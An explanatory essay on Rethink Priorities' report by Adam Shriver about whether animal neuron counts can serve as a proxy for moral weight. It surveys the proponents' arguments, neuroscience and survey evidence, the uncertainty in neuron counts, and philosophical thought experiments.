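# Rethink Priorities' report on neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight

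## What the report argues and the practice it answers

Charities, governments and donors sometimes have to compare benefits to animals with benefits to people, such as better housing for several thousand chickens and better health care for ten humans. One proposal is to weight an animal's welfare in proportion to its number of neurons, the nerve cells that carry signals through a brain. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, published Adam Shriver's report on this proposal, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*. Shriver concluded that neuron counts should not decide such comparisons alone, though they may be one input among several.

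In this debate, an animal's moral weight is the number by which people multiply its gains and losses in welfare to compare them with a human's. Nobody can measure moral weight directly, so people look for a proxy, something they can measure and use to estimate it. A neuron count is the number of nerve cells in an animal's brain or nervous system, about 86 billion in a human and 220 million in a chicken on Shriver's figures. The question of moral weight arises only for sentient animals, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Philosophers call these valenced experiences.

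The report belongs to the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities ran from May 2021 to October 2022 to help people divide resources between species. Rethink Priorities also published a shorter version as the fourth post in a sequence about the project. The project aimed to supply moral weights for 11 farmed species, and its researchers made some large assumptions to keep the task manageable. *Moral weights for animals*, a reader's notes, records several of them. One assumption was hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of valenced experiences. Another was that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

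Under these two assumptions, a human pain and a chicken pain of the same intensity and length matter equally, so a human's welfare can count for more than a chicken's only if the human's experiences contain more good or bad feeling. Shriver concludes that neuron counts bear on moral weight only if they influence how intense good and bad experiences are. Someone who thinks that friendship or achievement is part of welfare could also link neurons to moral weight through the abilities that such goods require, but hedonism rules this out.

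The project mostly estimated welfare ranges. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time, usually expressed relative to a human's. Shriver asked a broader question because neuron counts might track something else that matters morally, even if they track welfare ranges badly.

### Who proposed counting neurons

The idea was more than a decade old by then. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, including that of insects, discussed it in *Sentience and brain size* (2009), a post on a utilitarian discussion forum. He reported that several people had suggested to him that the capacity for suffering rises roughly with brain size. In his example, there are 10^18 insects, with a 0.1 probability that they can feel anything, and their suffering is one thousandth as intense as a human's. Their expected suffering then equals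 that of 10^14 humans, when only about 10^10 humans exist. Without the thousandfold discount, it equals that of 10^17 humans. Tomasik also warned against settling on one ratio. Someone who sees a 0.2 probability that insects suffer at least half as much as humans has an expected ratio of at least 0.1, a hundred times the one thousandth in his example.

In a later essay, *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* (2013), Tomasik called himself "genuinely undecided". A bigger brain runs more operations in parallel, but a pain that involves only a few neurons may be the worst thing in the world to a tiny animal. He thought moral weight could not be strictly proportional to neuron count, because small brains do a great deal with few cells. As a quick approximation, he suggested raising the neuron count to some power between 0 and 1. A human has about 10^5 times as many neurons as a cockroach but seemed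 to him to matter at most 10^2 times as much, which implies a power of at most 2/5. Rethink Priorities lists Tomasik among those who answer "Yes" to the use of neuron counts, a much firmer position than the one in his essay.

Standard economic policy analysis values an outcome by what humans would pay to bring it about or avoid it. If climate change kills billions of birds, the loss counts only as far as people mind it. To include the birds' own welfare, an analyst needs a conversion factor. If a further degree of warming costs one species of bird a million years of life, multiplying those years by the bird's capacity for well-being relative to a human's puts the loss on the same scale as human losses. Nobody has a good estimate of that capacity, so Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears suggested in *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) that neuron counts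 might serve as a proxy for it, much as economists use consumption to estimate how well people are doing. Budolfson later wrote about other tools for the same job with Bob Fischer, who led the Moral Weight Project (Rutgers, *Mark Budolfson and colleagues write in Science on recent methodological tools*, 2023).

Scott Alexander, who writes the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten, used neuron counts to compare cows with chickens. In *Moral Costs Of Chicken Vs. Beef* (2021), he calculated that the 250,000 calories of meat an average American eats each year take about half a cow or 80 chickens, since a cow yields 405,000 calories and a chicken 3,000. He found it hard to tell whether a cow's suffering matters more than a chicken's. If it scales with neurons, he reasoned, cows have six times as many cortical neurons as chickens (neurons in the brain's outer layer, or in the corresponding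 part of a bird's brain), and most people value a cow about ten times as highly. He rounded the ratio up to 20, and beef was still clearly the better choice. His conclusion depends little on the neuron count, because on his figures a cow would have to count for 160 chickens before chicken became the better choice.

The sixfold figure comes from Alexander's earlier post, *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019). For chickens, he used the 50 million cortical neurons of their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl. He found no number for cows, so he eyeballed 300 million from other ruminants of similar size. He later marked the post as partially retracted and wrote that he was no longer confident in it.

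William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, brought the idea to a general readership in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book on the moral importance of the long-term future. Browning and Veit (2025) observe that animals get a single subsection of one chapter. Shriver quoted from a draft in which MacAskill called the weighting "a very rough heuristic" and said he could not tell whether it gave human experience too much weight or too little. In the published book, as quoted in Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022), he still hedges, calling neuron count "a rough proxy". He concluded in the draft that the weighted interests of "farmed animals" are fairly small compared with those of humans, but in the book he changed the phrase to "farm land animals".

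The book's figures, 80 billion neurons for a human and 200 million for a chicken, make one person equal to 400 chickens. The 25 billion chickens alive at any one time then count for as much as 62.5 million people. MacAskill calculated that humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one. Wild fish, however, outweigh humans by seventeen to one. So animals can still carry great weight in total under this proxy, even though each chicken counts for little.

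Shriver acknowledges that none of these writers claimed a direct relationship between neurons and moral weight, and that some regarded the neuron count as a stopgap until somebody finds a better measure.

### The 390-to-1 multiplier

Shriver's figures are 86 billion neurons for a human and 220 million for a chicken, a ratio of about 390 to 1. If moral weight rises in proportion to neurons, one unit of chicken welfare is worth 1/390, or 0.002564, of a unit of human welfare. Alexander's cortical figures give a similar ratio, 320 chickens to a human.

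In Shriver's example, humans and chickens both move from six to eight on a ten-point scale, and he treats that as a gain of two units for each. The scale therefore measures how well an individual is doing by the standards of its own species, and the multiplier converts from one species' scale to another's. Using a multiplier is consistent with the principle that equal welfare counts equally, because two points on a chicken's scale may be less welfare than two points on a human's.

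The example sets ten humans against 5,000 chickens, with each individual gaining two units:

- Humans: 10 × 2 = 20
- Chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64

Shriver gives 12.82 for the chickens and concludes that the method favours the humans. That number is 5,000 × 0.002564, which omits the two units of welfare. When they are included, the method favours the chickens. The error does not affect Shriver's argument, because the example only illustrates how people would use a multiplier, and his case against relying on one does not depend on which group the method favours.

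If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, 3,900 chickens balance ten humans. That number can change a lot if the relation isn't linear. With Tomasik's power of 2/5, the ratio of 390 shrinks to about 11, so about 110 chickens balance ten humans. If a chicken counts as much as a human, ten chickens do. Shriver notes that proponents generally assume a linear relation, though other functions are possible. More accurate neuron counts would not help anyone choose between these functions.

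### Two versions and one conclusion

The full report and the shorter version differ in tone. The full report has an even-handed title, and in it Shriver grants that relying on neuron counts alone would be an "improvement over many current methods". He is thinking chiefly of economics, where analysts usually give animals no weight. If a pig has some welfare, a positive weight is closer to the truth than zero as long as it is less than twice the correct weight. Shriver thinks neuron counts are unlikely to exceed that limit because they favour humans so heavily. He regards this as a limited point in their favour, because many other methods, including intuition, also improve on zero, and he expects neuron counts to reinforce people's bias towards their own species.

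In the shorter version, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Rethink Priorities declares that the three strongest arguments for the proxy "all fail". It also makes a broader claim there than in the full report. In the full report, Shriver writes that no straightforward evidence links differences in neuron count within a species to differences in what its members can do, and that such differences are generally small compared with those between species. In the shorter version, Rethink Priorities claims there is no such evidence that differences "within or between species" reliably predict capacities relevant to welfare. Evidence about variation among humans cannot by itself support the claim about differences between species, which is the comparison donors and economists want to make.

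One reader of the shorter version objected that everybody had offered neuron counts as an imperfect proxy, and asked why being imperfect meant they shouldn't be used. Another wanted weights that government economists could put into a spreadsheet, and pointed out that estimates of neuron number are easy to find for almost any species, while results from tests of learning or self-recognition are not. Both versions reach nearly the same conclusion, that neuron counts should be one weighted contributor among many to an overall estimate of moral weight, alongside evidence that a species has particular capacities relevant to welfare. The objections are good ones against the title but weaker against this conclusion. Shriver does not say how large the contribution should be, and he concedes that building such a combined measure has its own difficulties.

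His main reason for demoting the count is a trade-off between ease of measurement and reliability. Neurons can be counted, but their number is an unreliable guide. Information-processing capacity, meaning how much information a brain can process in a given time, seems more likely to matter, particularly in the parts of the brain that bear on welfare. But that capacity depends on the connections between neurons and their firing rates as well as on their number, and nobody can yet measure all of this for a whole brain. A defender of neuron counts can answer that economists face the same trade-off with income and use income anyway. Whether this answer works depends on how closely neuron number and processing capacity are correlated across species, and on whether processing capacity has much to do with how intensely an animal feels.

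Shriver's report does not cover artificial intelligence, though he notes that the same reasoning might in principle extend to it. Besides the rough fit between neuron counts and people's intuitions about which animals matter more, he examines four main arguments for the proxy. The first is that neuron counts correlate with intelligence, and intelligence with moral weight. The second is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or more valenced experience. The third is that an animal needs a certain number of neurons to have morally relevant abilities. The fourth is that larger brains may contain more conscious subsystems, hypothetical parts with experiences of their own. Rethink Priorities examined this last idea in a separate report.

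## Measurements of brains, behaviour and opinion

The argument from intelligence has more research behind it than any other argument for counting neurons. Researchers can test the link between neurons and intelligence, though whether intelligence matters morally is a philosophical question.

### Neurons and intelligence across species

Biologists first looked for a link between intelligence and brain size, with little success. In a 2012 paper that Shriver quotes, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel observed that an elephant's brain is two to three times as large as a human's, and that the brains of several whales and dolphins are four to six times as large. Dicke and Roth added in 2016 that if brain size determined intelligence, horses would be more intelligent than chimpanzees. Dividing brain size by body size doesn't help, because shrews then rank as the most intelligent mammals.

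A more refined measure, the encephalisation quotient, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Humans score highest, at seven or eight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests, and an African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. Even so, when a reader asked Rethink Priorities for a single workable proxy, the team suggested something like this quotient, because it corrects for body size and so doesn't discount many animals as heavily as neuron counts do. That is an advantage only if neuron counts discount those animals too heavily.

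Counting neurons directly might avoid these problems. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) examined the brain of one adult male African elephant. They turned the tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and used an antibody that attaches to neurons to identify which nuclei belonged to them. The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex held 5.6 billion, about a third of the 16.3 billion in the human cortex.

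The team concluded that intelligence correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex, not the number in the whole brain. They had earlier proposed the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, but the elephant has far more of these neurons than humans do. Leaving out the cerebellum puts humans ahead, as expected, though one elephant is weak evidence for doing so. If moral weight is proportional to all neurons, an elephant counts as much as three humans, but if it is proportional to cortical neurons, an elephant counts a third as much as one human.

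Recent work supports a real but loose connection between neuron counts and animals' abilities. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reviewed what neuron counts predict in living animals, as part of a debate about whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* could have thought like a primate. They accept that counts correlate with some abilities but consider the correlation too noisy to predict behaviour. They knew of only one study that had combined measured neuron numbers with statistics that allow for shared ancestry. It found that birds with more neurons more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild, but it also found links between this behaviour and relative measures. The evidence remains ambiguous among primates, whose cognition researchers have studied most.

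Caspar and colleagues also find that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers across mammals, 60% across birds and around 90% within primates. Humans have roughly the number expected for a primate of their weight. A neuron multiplier therefore partly weights animals by body mass. For example, the brains of southern elephant seals average 1,431 grams in males and 899 grams in females. If their neuron numbers differ in the same proportion, a male's pain would matter over 50% more than a female's under a strict multiplier.

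If neurons add ability, the effect might also appear within a species, but the evidence for this is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and perform better on cognitive tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no such benefit. Human studies, which measure neuron number indirectly, find a moderate link that differs between the sexes. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, a brain-scanning study, linked higher intelligence to larger brains with more neurons, but also to sparser branching of the fibres that receive signals. In contrast, *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, which examined individual human cells, linked higher IQ to larger and more complex branches and to faster electrical signals. Both studies linked intelligence to features of neurons other than their number.

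### Neurons and processing capacity

Shriver argues that the fit is loose because information-processing capacity depends on more than the number of neurons. A neuron collects signals from other neurons and fires once they cross a threshold. Its signal travels along a fibre and passes to further neurons at connections called synapses, and the neuron must recover before it can fire again. How much a brain can process in a second therefore depends on how many connections it has, how far apart its neurons are, how fast signals travel and how quickly each neuron recovers. It also depends on energy, and the bee researcher Lars Chittka pointed out in 2009 that smaller brains tend to burn more energy per gram, which allows them to do more computation for their size. Some invertebrates are harder still to compare, because many of their neurons use graded signals, which vary in strength, instead of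 simply firing or staying silent.

One reader of the shorter version replied that these other factors probably rise with neuron count. If so, neuron count would predict processing capacity well even if it contributed only a small part of it. The objection is probably right about connections, since more neurons generally make more synapses. It looks wrong about distance and energy, where small brains have the advantage. A sweat bee has about two million neurons per milligram of brain, according to the University of Arizona's *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, while an elephant has fewer than 4,000 per milligram of cortical grey matter.

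Still, Chittka himself wrote that computing power depends mainly on the numbers of neurons and connections. For a chicken's brain to match a human's, each of its neurons would have to process about 390 times as much as a human neuron, and Shriver offers no evidence of a difference that large. His point is stronger for animals whose neuron counts are fairly close. Researchers also keep using neuron number for practical reasons. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, one of the guppy studies, lists the same complications but still treats neuron number as the most feasible proxy for cognitive ability.

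Bees are the favourite counterexample because they can do much more than their neuron count alone would suggest. A honeybee has about a million neurons, so a linear multiplier makes one human equal to some 90,000 bees. A research review by Chittka and Jeremy Niven found that honeybees can count, sort pictures of dogs or human faces into categories, and learn the concepts "same" and "different" (Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*). Rethink Priorities adds that bees play and can recognise an object by one sense when they know it from another.

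But the bee research also raises a problem for people who would rather test for abilities. Chittka's colleagues simulated a miniature brain with four nerve cells that could count small numbers of items (Queen Mary University of London's *Bees Can Count with Small Number of Nerve Cells in Their Brains*). If four cells are enough for counting, an animal's success at counting is weak evidence that it feels anything, let alone that it feels intensely. The same doubt applies to any other ability that needs only a tiny circuit.

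### Pain in the human brain

Under hedonism, intelligence is at best an indirect clue to moral weight. A more direct test would be whether more neurons are associated with stronger feelings. Humans are the best subjects for this because they can report how much something hurts.

Some studies do find a positive link. Erpelding and colleagues (2012), whose work Shriver describes, found that people with thicker cortex in the region that maps bodily sensation were more sensitive to painful heat and cold. Teutsch and colleagues (2008) subjected healthy volunteers to 20 minutes of painful stimulation over eight days, after which several brain regions had grown. But studies of chronic pain usually find the reverse. Davis and colleagues (2008) found thinner cortex in people with irritable bowel syndrome, and many other studies report that regions associated with pain have shrunk in patients with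 chronic pain.

Thickness and volume are also poor measures of neuron number. An adult cortex is very unlikely to grow many new neurons in eight days, so the growth that Teutsch's team saw probably came from other changes in the tissue. These studies therefore provide little evidence for or against neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight.

Brain activity is a second possible measure. Scanners detect it indirectly, through the flow of oxygen-rich blood. When a person reports more pain, activity usually rises in several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which both help make pain unpleasant. But two people who rate their pain eight out of ten can show quite different activity, so for a long time researchers could not tell from a scan how much pain somebody was in.

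In 2013 Wager and colleagues trained a machine-learning program to recognise acute physical pain from brain scans, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The program relied on decreases in activity in some places as well as increases in others. Shriver infers that pain depends on the pattern of activity and that the total amount is a bad guide to it. He also reports that, as of 2022, no scan could reliably identify pain across all conditions, and no leading neuroscientist had suggested that the number of neurons in a region predicts how much pain a person feels. He allows that a set of neurons too small for scanners to pick out might have a simple relationship with pain.

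This is decent evidence against the slogan "more active neurons, more pain". It is much weaker evidence about how chickens compare with humans, because neuron counts differ much less between people than between species. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports that one person may have twice as many cortical neurons as another, or more. A human has 390 times as many neurons as a chicken.

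A twofold difference might be enough to test a strictly proportional relationship if researchers could measure the intensity of pain on a common scale, but they can't. People rate a pain against the worst pain they know or can imagine. Someone who felt everything twice as strongly would also have a worst pain twice as bad, so they might give the same rating. Human studies can show how the brain encodes pain within one person's range, but nobody has used them to measure how wide that range is, and a moral weight is supposed to capture differences in that width.

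### What people say animals are worth

Opinion surveys provide another kind of evidence. In 2019 Alexander asked his followers on the social network Tumblr how many animals of various species equal one adult human in moral value. Fifty people answered, and their median answers closely matched the animals' cortical neuron counts. A reader using the name Tibbar then put a similar question to 263 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they gave animals far more value than the Tumblr users had.

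Rethink Priorities tried to explain the difference with a survey of 526 Mechanical Turk workers, which David Moss and Willem Sleegers wrote up. Much of the difference depended on how the analysts treated people who refused to name any number. The medians resembled Alexander's when the analysts counted a refusal as a number too high to name, and Tibbar's when they left refusals out. The table gives the number of animals equal to one human, first by cortical neurons and then by the median answer in each survey.

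| Animal | By neurons | Alexander (50 people) | Tibbar (263 people) | 526 people, refusals counted | 526 people, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 40 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 75 |

The highest median for lobsters is about 53 times the lowest, yet every column correlates strongly with neuron count. When Moss and Sleegers replaced the numbers with the animals' ranks, from one to six, the correlation became even stronger in both their own data and Alexander's. The correlation therefore cannot show that people's numbers match neuron counts. It mostly reflects that people put chimpanzees near the top and lobsters at the bottom.

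Moss later explained in a comment on Rethink Priorities' shorter version that the surveys cover only a few very different animals, and that those with more neurons also have bigger brains and higher encephalisation quotients. He found similarly strong correlations when he replaced neuron count with either of those measures, or replaced people's trade-offs with a crude score for how much they care about each animal. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to survey more species in which these features don't rise together, such as birds that pack many neurons into small brains, and nobody seems to have done so.

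Respondents also disagreed widely, and very few held views close to the medians. Depending on the species, between 14% and 33% of the 526 respondents valued one animal as highly as one human, while 18% to 32% thought that no number of animals could equal a human. The number of chickens judged equal to one human was seven at the 20th percentile, 1,000 at the median and 10,000 at the 60th percentile. Moss and Sleegers also found that most individuals' answers correlated strongly with neuron count, but ranking animals in the usual order is enough to produce such a correlation.

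Even if a better survey found a close match, it would show only that neuron counts agree with popular opinion, which may be wrong. Shriver points out that a cuteness scale would also fit people's moral intuitions, since they find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, pigs cuter than chickens and chickens cuter than shrimp, but no one proposes to weight welfare by cuteness.

### How reliable the counts are

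Someone who accepts the proxy still has to decide which neurons to count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cortex and roughly 69 billion in the cerebellum. People born without a cerebellum move clumsily but are conscious. If cerebellar neurons add nothing to experience, most of the neurons in a whole-brain count are irrelevant to moral weight.

Leaving out the cerebellum lowers the ratio of human to chicken neurons only from 390 to about 320, because the chicken's total falls too. *Correcting a misconception*, a medical student's post, notes that the human total does not change by an order of magnitude. Elephants and whales are the serious exceptions, because their cerebellums hold an unusually large share of their neurons. The cerebellum may also be relevant, since Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite evidence that it contributes to thinking as well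 as movement.

Counting only neurons in the cortex may leave out the ones that produce good and bad feelings. According to a reply to a reader in the discussion under the shorter version, prominent researchers, including the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, doubt that such feelings arise in the cortex, even in mammals. Insects have no cortex, and it is unclear which of their neurons should be counted instead.

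Neuron counts can be badly wrong. Researchers using an older method, which extrapolates from thin slices of tissue, estimated that the northern minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half of one whale's brain and doubled the resulting count. They found 3.2 billion, a quarter of the earlier figure. Caspar and colleagues had cited whales as having more cortical neurons than humans but no greater intelligence, and they withdrew the argument after the new count.

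The figures for farmed fish are closer to guesses. Rethink Priorities used 8 to 13 million neurons for both salmon and carp. The numbers come from a study of zebrafish, which weigh less than a gram, while an adult salmon can weigh three kilograms. They are also counts of all brain cells, not just neurons. The team later described the range as the lowest reasonable estimate and explained that nobody had counted the neurons of a salmon or a carp.

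A rough alternative is to estimate a fish's neuron count from its body weight, using the relation between the two across 131 species, and then divide by 15 because fish have small brains for their size. This gives about 130 million neurons for a salmon and 74 million for a carp. The method is also shaky, since it gives far too few neurons for a zebrafish even before the division. If moral weight scales linearly with neuron count, one human equals 8,600 salmon if a salmon has 10 million neurons, or about 660 if it has 130 million.

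Even the human figure of 86 billion neurons comes from very few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71. He calculated that so small a sample supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion for the population average. Another team used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, which supports a range of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains were lighter, but Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap.

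Roberto Lent, whose group carried out the study of the women, defended the usual number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death, but he too recommended caution in using such estimates. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, Goriely's full range of 61 to 99 billion would make one human equal to between 277 and 450 chickens. The choice of formula matters much more, since Tomasik's power of 2/5 brings the number down to about 11.

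## Thought experiments and theories of consciousness

Nobody can compare the intensity of a human's pain with a chicken's by scanning their brains, which is why much of the debate relies on philosophical argument. Proponents of neuron counts have published few explicit arguments, so Shriver had to construct several for them.

Identity theory holds that conscious states are physical states of the brain, usually states of its neurons. Functionalism holds that a state is a pain because of how it responds to injury, affects other mental states and changes behaviour. Identity theory seems to support counting neurons more than functionalism does, because it treats neurons as what experience is made of. But many experiences feel neither good nor bad, so a hedonist would want to count only the neurons underlying pleasure and pain, or else assume that their number rises with the total.

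### Adding up neurons

The simplest argument assumes that each neuron is slightly conscious and that anything conscious has some moral weight. A brain's moral weight is then the sum of its neurons' moral weights. Panpsychists, who think consciousness exists everywhere in nature, might accept that a neuron is conscious, and so might people who think all information processing is conscious. Few people hold either view, but someone who gives one of them a probability of 1/10 may still feel obliged to give larger brains some extra moral weight.

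Shriver replies that even this small probability should make no difference. The same neuron could be part of a circuit for pain, a circuit for pleasure or one that produces no feeling at all, and some neurons probably are involved in both pain and pleasure. On its own, a neuron is as likely to contain something good as something bad, so adding one doesn't change the expected value of the brain. The same goes for any larger circuit that could play all these roles. The reply is weaker if pain neurons have some physical property that makes their activity painful, as an identity theorist might suppose.

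A proponent can also say that the whole brain determines whether an experience is good or bad, while each neuron adds to the amount of it. Shriver tests this idea with two small networks, the first of which has eight neurons. The second is the same, except that he replaces one direct connection with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The second network has 13 neurons, or 62.5% more, but gives the same output for every input. If each neuron adds moral weight, the second network might have 62.5% more of it without any possible difference in behaviour. Shriver finds this implausible and thinks it would make the theory essentially untestable.

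Real brains rarely keep neurons like these. Evolution works against useless tissue, and a developing brain prunes redundant cells. A proponent of neuron counts can therefore argue that extra neurons in real animals nearly always do some work, and that a proxy only has to be right about real animals. Shriver accepts that this gives the proxy some support, but adds that many realistic circuits of different sizes could perform identical operations. But if idle neurons add nothing, then what matters is the work neurons do, and extra neurons may only sharpen eyesight or control a bigger body.

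Another argument assumes that pain gets stronger as more neurons fire in the circuits that process it, and that larger brains have more such neurons. Shriver denies that firing and pain have any fixed relation, because neurons differ so much in their influence. One neuron may always make its neighbour fire, another may raise the chance by 25%, a third by 10%, and inhibitory neurons lower it. An animal could therefore evolve to pull away from a flame when a few neurons fire, when a great many do, or only when they fire in a certain pattern. Any response also has a maximum, beyond which more firing makes no observable difference. An animal needs to rank dangers correctly and react in time, and Shriver sees no evolutionary reason for its total pain to keep increasing with brain size.

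Tomasik illustrates the point in *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* with Harry, a human doing jumping jacks to music, and Sam, a snail. Harry's knee sends 50 "ouch" signals while his brain generates 500 signals of enjoyment, and he barely notices the pain. Sam gets 50 "ouch" signals and only five of enjoyment, and he recoils. Carl Shulman replied that Harry could make nearly the same choices if all his pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, but would remember the earlier ones as more intense. Tomasik answered that the same is true of Sam. Each can compare his feelings only with his own past, so their memories don't show whose pain is worse.

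A purely relative measure of pain has absurd results when taken to its limit. A branch predictor, a circuit in a computer chip that guesses which instructions will come next, can only be right or wrong, so a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Tomasik considers that trivial compared with a zebra being torn apart while conscious.

Shriver's argument about firing removes one reason to think that bigger brains feel more, but it doesn't show that they feel the same amount as smaller ones. If extra neurons doubled an animal's pain, evolution could keep its behaviour unchanged by halving its reaction to any given amount of pain. Functionalists can resist this possibility because they tie the strength of a feeling to its effects, but others have less reason to resist it.

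### Intelligence, richness and thresholds

Even if neuron counts and intelligence were closely linked, the argument from intelligence would still depend on more intelligent animals having more moral weight. Against this, Shriver cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who points out that people don't dismiss the pain of children, the elderly or people with cognitive impairments just because they would score lower on an intelligence test. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't itself make pain matter more, but weaker evidence about whether more intelligent species have stronger feelings, since a child's brain is much more like an adult's than a chicken's is.

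Hedonists need a link between intelligence and feelings, but greater intelligence could either increase or reduce suffering. Intelligence usually means the ability to think abstractly or to use knowledge to change one's surroundings, and we can easily imagine this ability growing while feelings stay the same. It might even reduce suffering, because a person in pain can think about when it will end. But a person can also dread a pain that a chicken can't foresee. Shriver also considers a nonlinear relation, in which an animal with too few neurons might be unable to suffer at all, while more neurons might increase suffering within some middle range.

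According to the argument from richness, more neurons allow an animal to represent more of the world, and a richer experience contains more welfare. Neurons can therefore matter even if they don't count under the argument from intelligence. For example, neurons that map a larger body may add nothing to intelligence, but they might make an experience richer by letting the animal feel more points on its body.

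Shriver asks what kind of richness would matter for welfare. Suppose two people enjoy some blueberries equally, but one notices many more differences in taste and texture. For a hedonist, both gain the same welfare because their enjoyment is the same. To affect welfare, richness would have to be in the good or bad feeling itself, for example in an ability to distinguish more degrees of pain.

Even if more neurons let an animal feel finer differences, they may not increase its welfare range. In an unpublished draft that Shriver describes, the philosopher Henry Shevlin proposed two accounts of what happens when an animal gains finer feelings, such as when a species that can feel ten degrees of pain evolves to feel a hundred. On the compression account, the hundred degrees fit into the old range, so the worst pain stays as bad as it was. On the expansion account, the new degrees extend the range,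 so the worst pain becomes worse. More neurons would increase the welfare range only on the expansion account, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it.

Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim draw much the same distinction between the range of an animal's feelings and their resolution. In the discussion under the shorter version of Rethink Priorities' report, Alonso explained that the two can vary independently, so a species might have fine gradations of pain without feeling extreme pain. Tests of how well an animal tells mild pain from moderate pain therefore can't show how bad its worst pain is.

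*Experience size* (trammell 2024) sets out another option for hedonists at length. Two experiences can be equally intense but differ in size, much as one person can have a wider field of vision than another. An ache in both arms is worse than an ache in one, even if the ache is no more intense. Similarly, a human and a fly might feel equally intense pain, but the human's experience might have room for more of it. If so, Shriver was wrong to say that, under hedonism, neurons can add moral weight only by making feelings more intense.

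Bob Fischer and trammell disagree most sharply about people whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Both accept that this leaves two subjects, each of whom feels one side of the body. Fischer thinks each has about the same capacity for welfare as the original person, which makes an ice bath roughly 1.98 times as bad after the operation as before. On trammell's view, each experience is half the size, so the bath is about 0.99 times as bad. It seems odd that cutting a working brain in two should nearly double what it can suffer. If further cuts kept increasing the total, it would still have to fall at some point, because disconnected neurons presumably feel nothing.

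Michael St. Jules, who worked with Fischer and Shriver on conscious subsystems, replied that a pain's location belongs to its sensory side. Its unpleasantness may have no location, since physical pain and the pain of rejection involve some of the same brain structures. He acknowledged that researchers have not settled this. Someone replied to him that people plainly can feel pain in one hand and not the other. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* includes a related open question about whether pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are. Even if experiences differ in size, someone would still have to show that size rises with the number of neurons, and by how much.

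According to the argument from thresholds, an animal with more neurons should have more of the abilities that matter morally. Shriver accepts that each ability requires some minimum number of neurons. Pain seems to require a representation of the body, a way to register intensity and a connection to behaviour. But bees do a great deal with few neurons, and he argues that if certain abilities matter, researchers should test for them directly. Candidates include reversal learning, in which an animal changes its choice when the rewards switch, and trace conditioning, in which it links two events separated by a gap in time.

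Neuron counts could still serve as evidence that an animal has an ability, which would help with the many species that nobody has tested. This use doesn't assume hedonism or functionalism. But it doesn't justify multiplying by 390, because an animal with twice as many neurons as an ability requires doesn't have the ability twice.

### Conscious subsystems

A larger brain might also contain more subjects who feel things. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the idea that parts of a brain have experiences that the person or animal as a whole cannot report. They give this argument for it:

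1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated on their own.
2. A part that would be conscious on its own is also conscious inside a larger conscious brain.
3. Therefore, some parts of brains are conscious.

A thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978 supports the claim about larger brains. In it, a billion people in China use radios to carry out the operations of one human mind and control an artificial body for an hour. Functionalism seems to imply that the whole system is conscious, and the people in it are still conscious. Block meant this as an objection to functionalism. Many researchers avoid the result by adding a rule that no conscious system can contain another, but some accept the result.

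Shulman's argument supports the claim about parts on their own. He argues that a human brain has many parts at least as complex as an insect's brain, so anyone who gives insects some chance of being conscious should give these parts some chance too. St. Jules had earlier argued that several leading theories of consciousness support the same conclusion. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many other parts. A smaller part of the brain can also broadcast a state to everything within it. Unless the broadcast has to reach the whole brain, that part would be conscious too.

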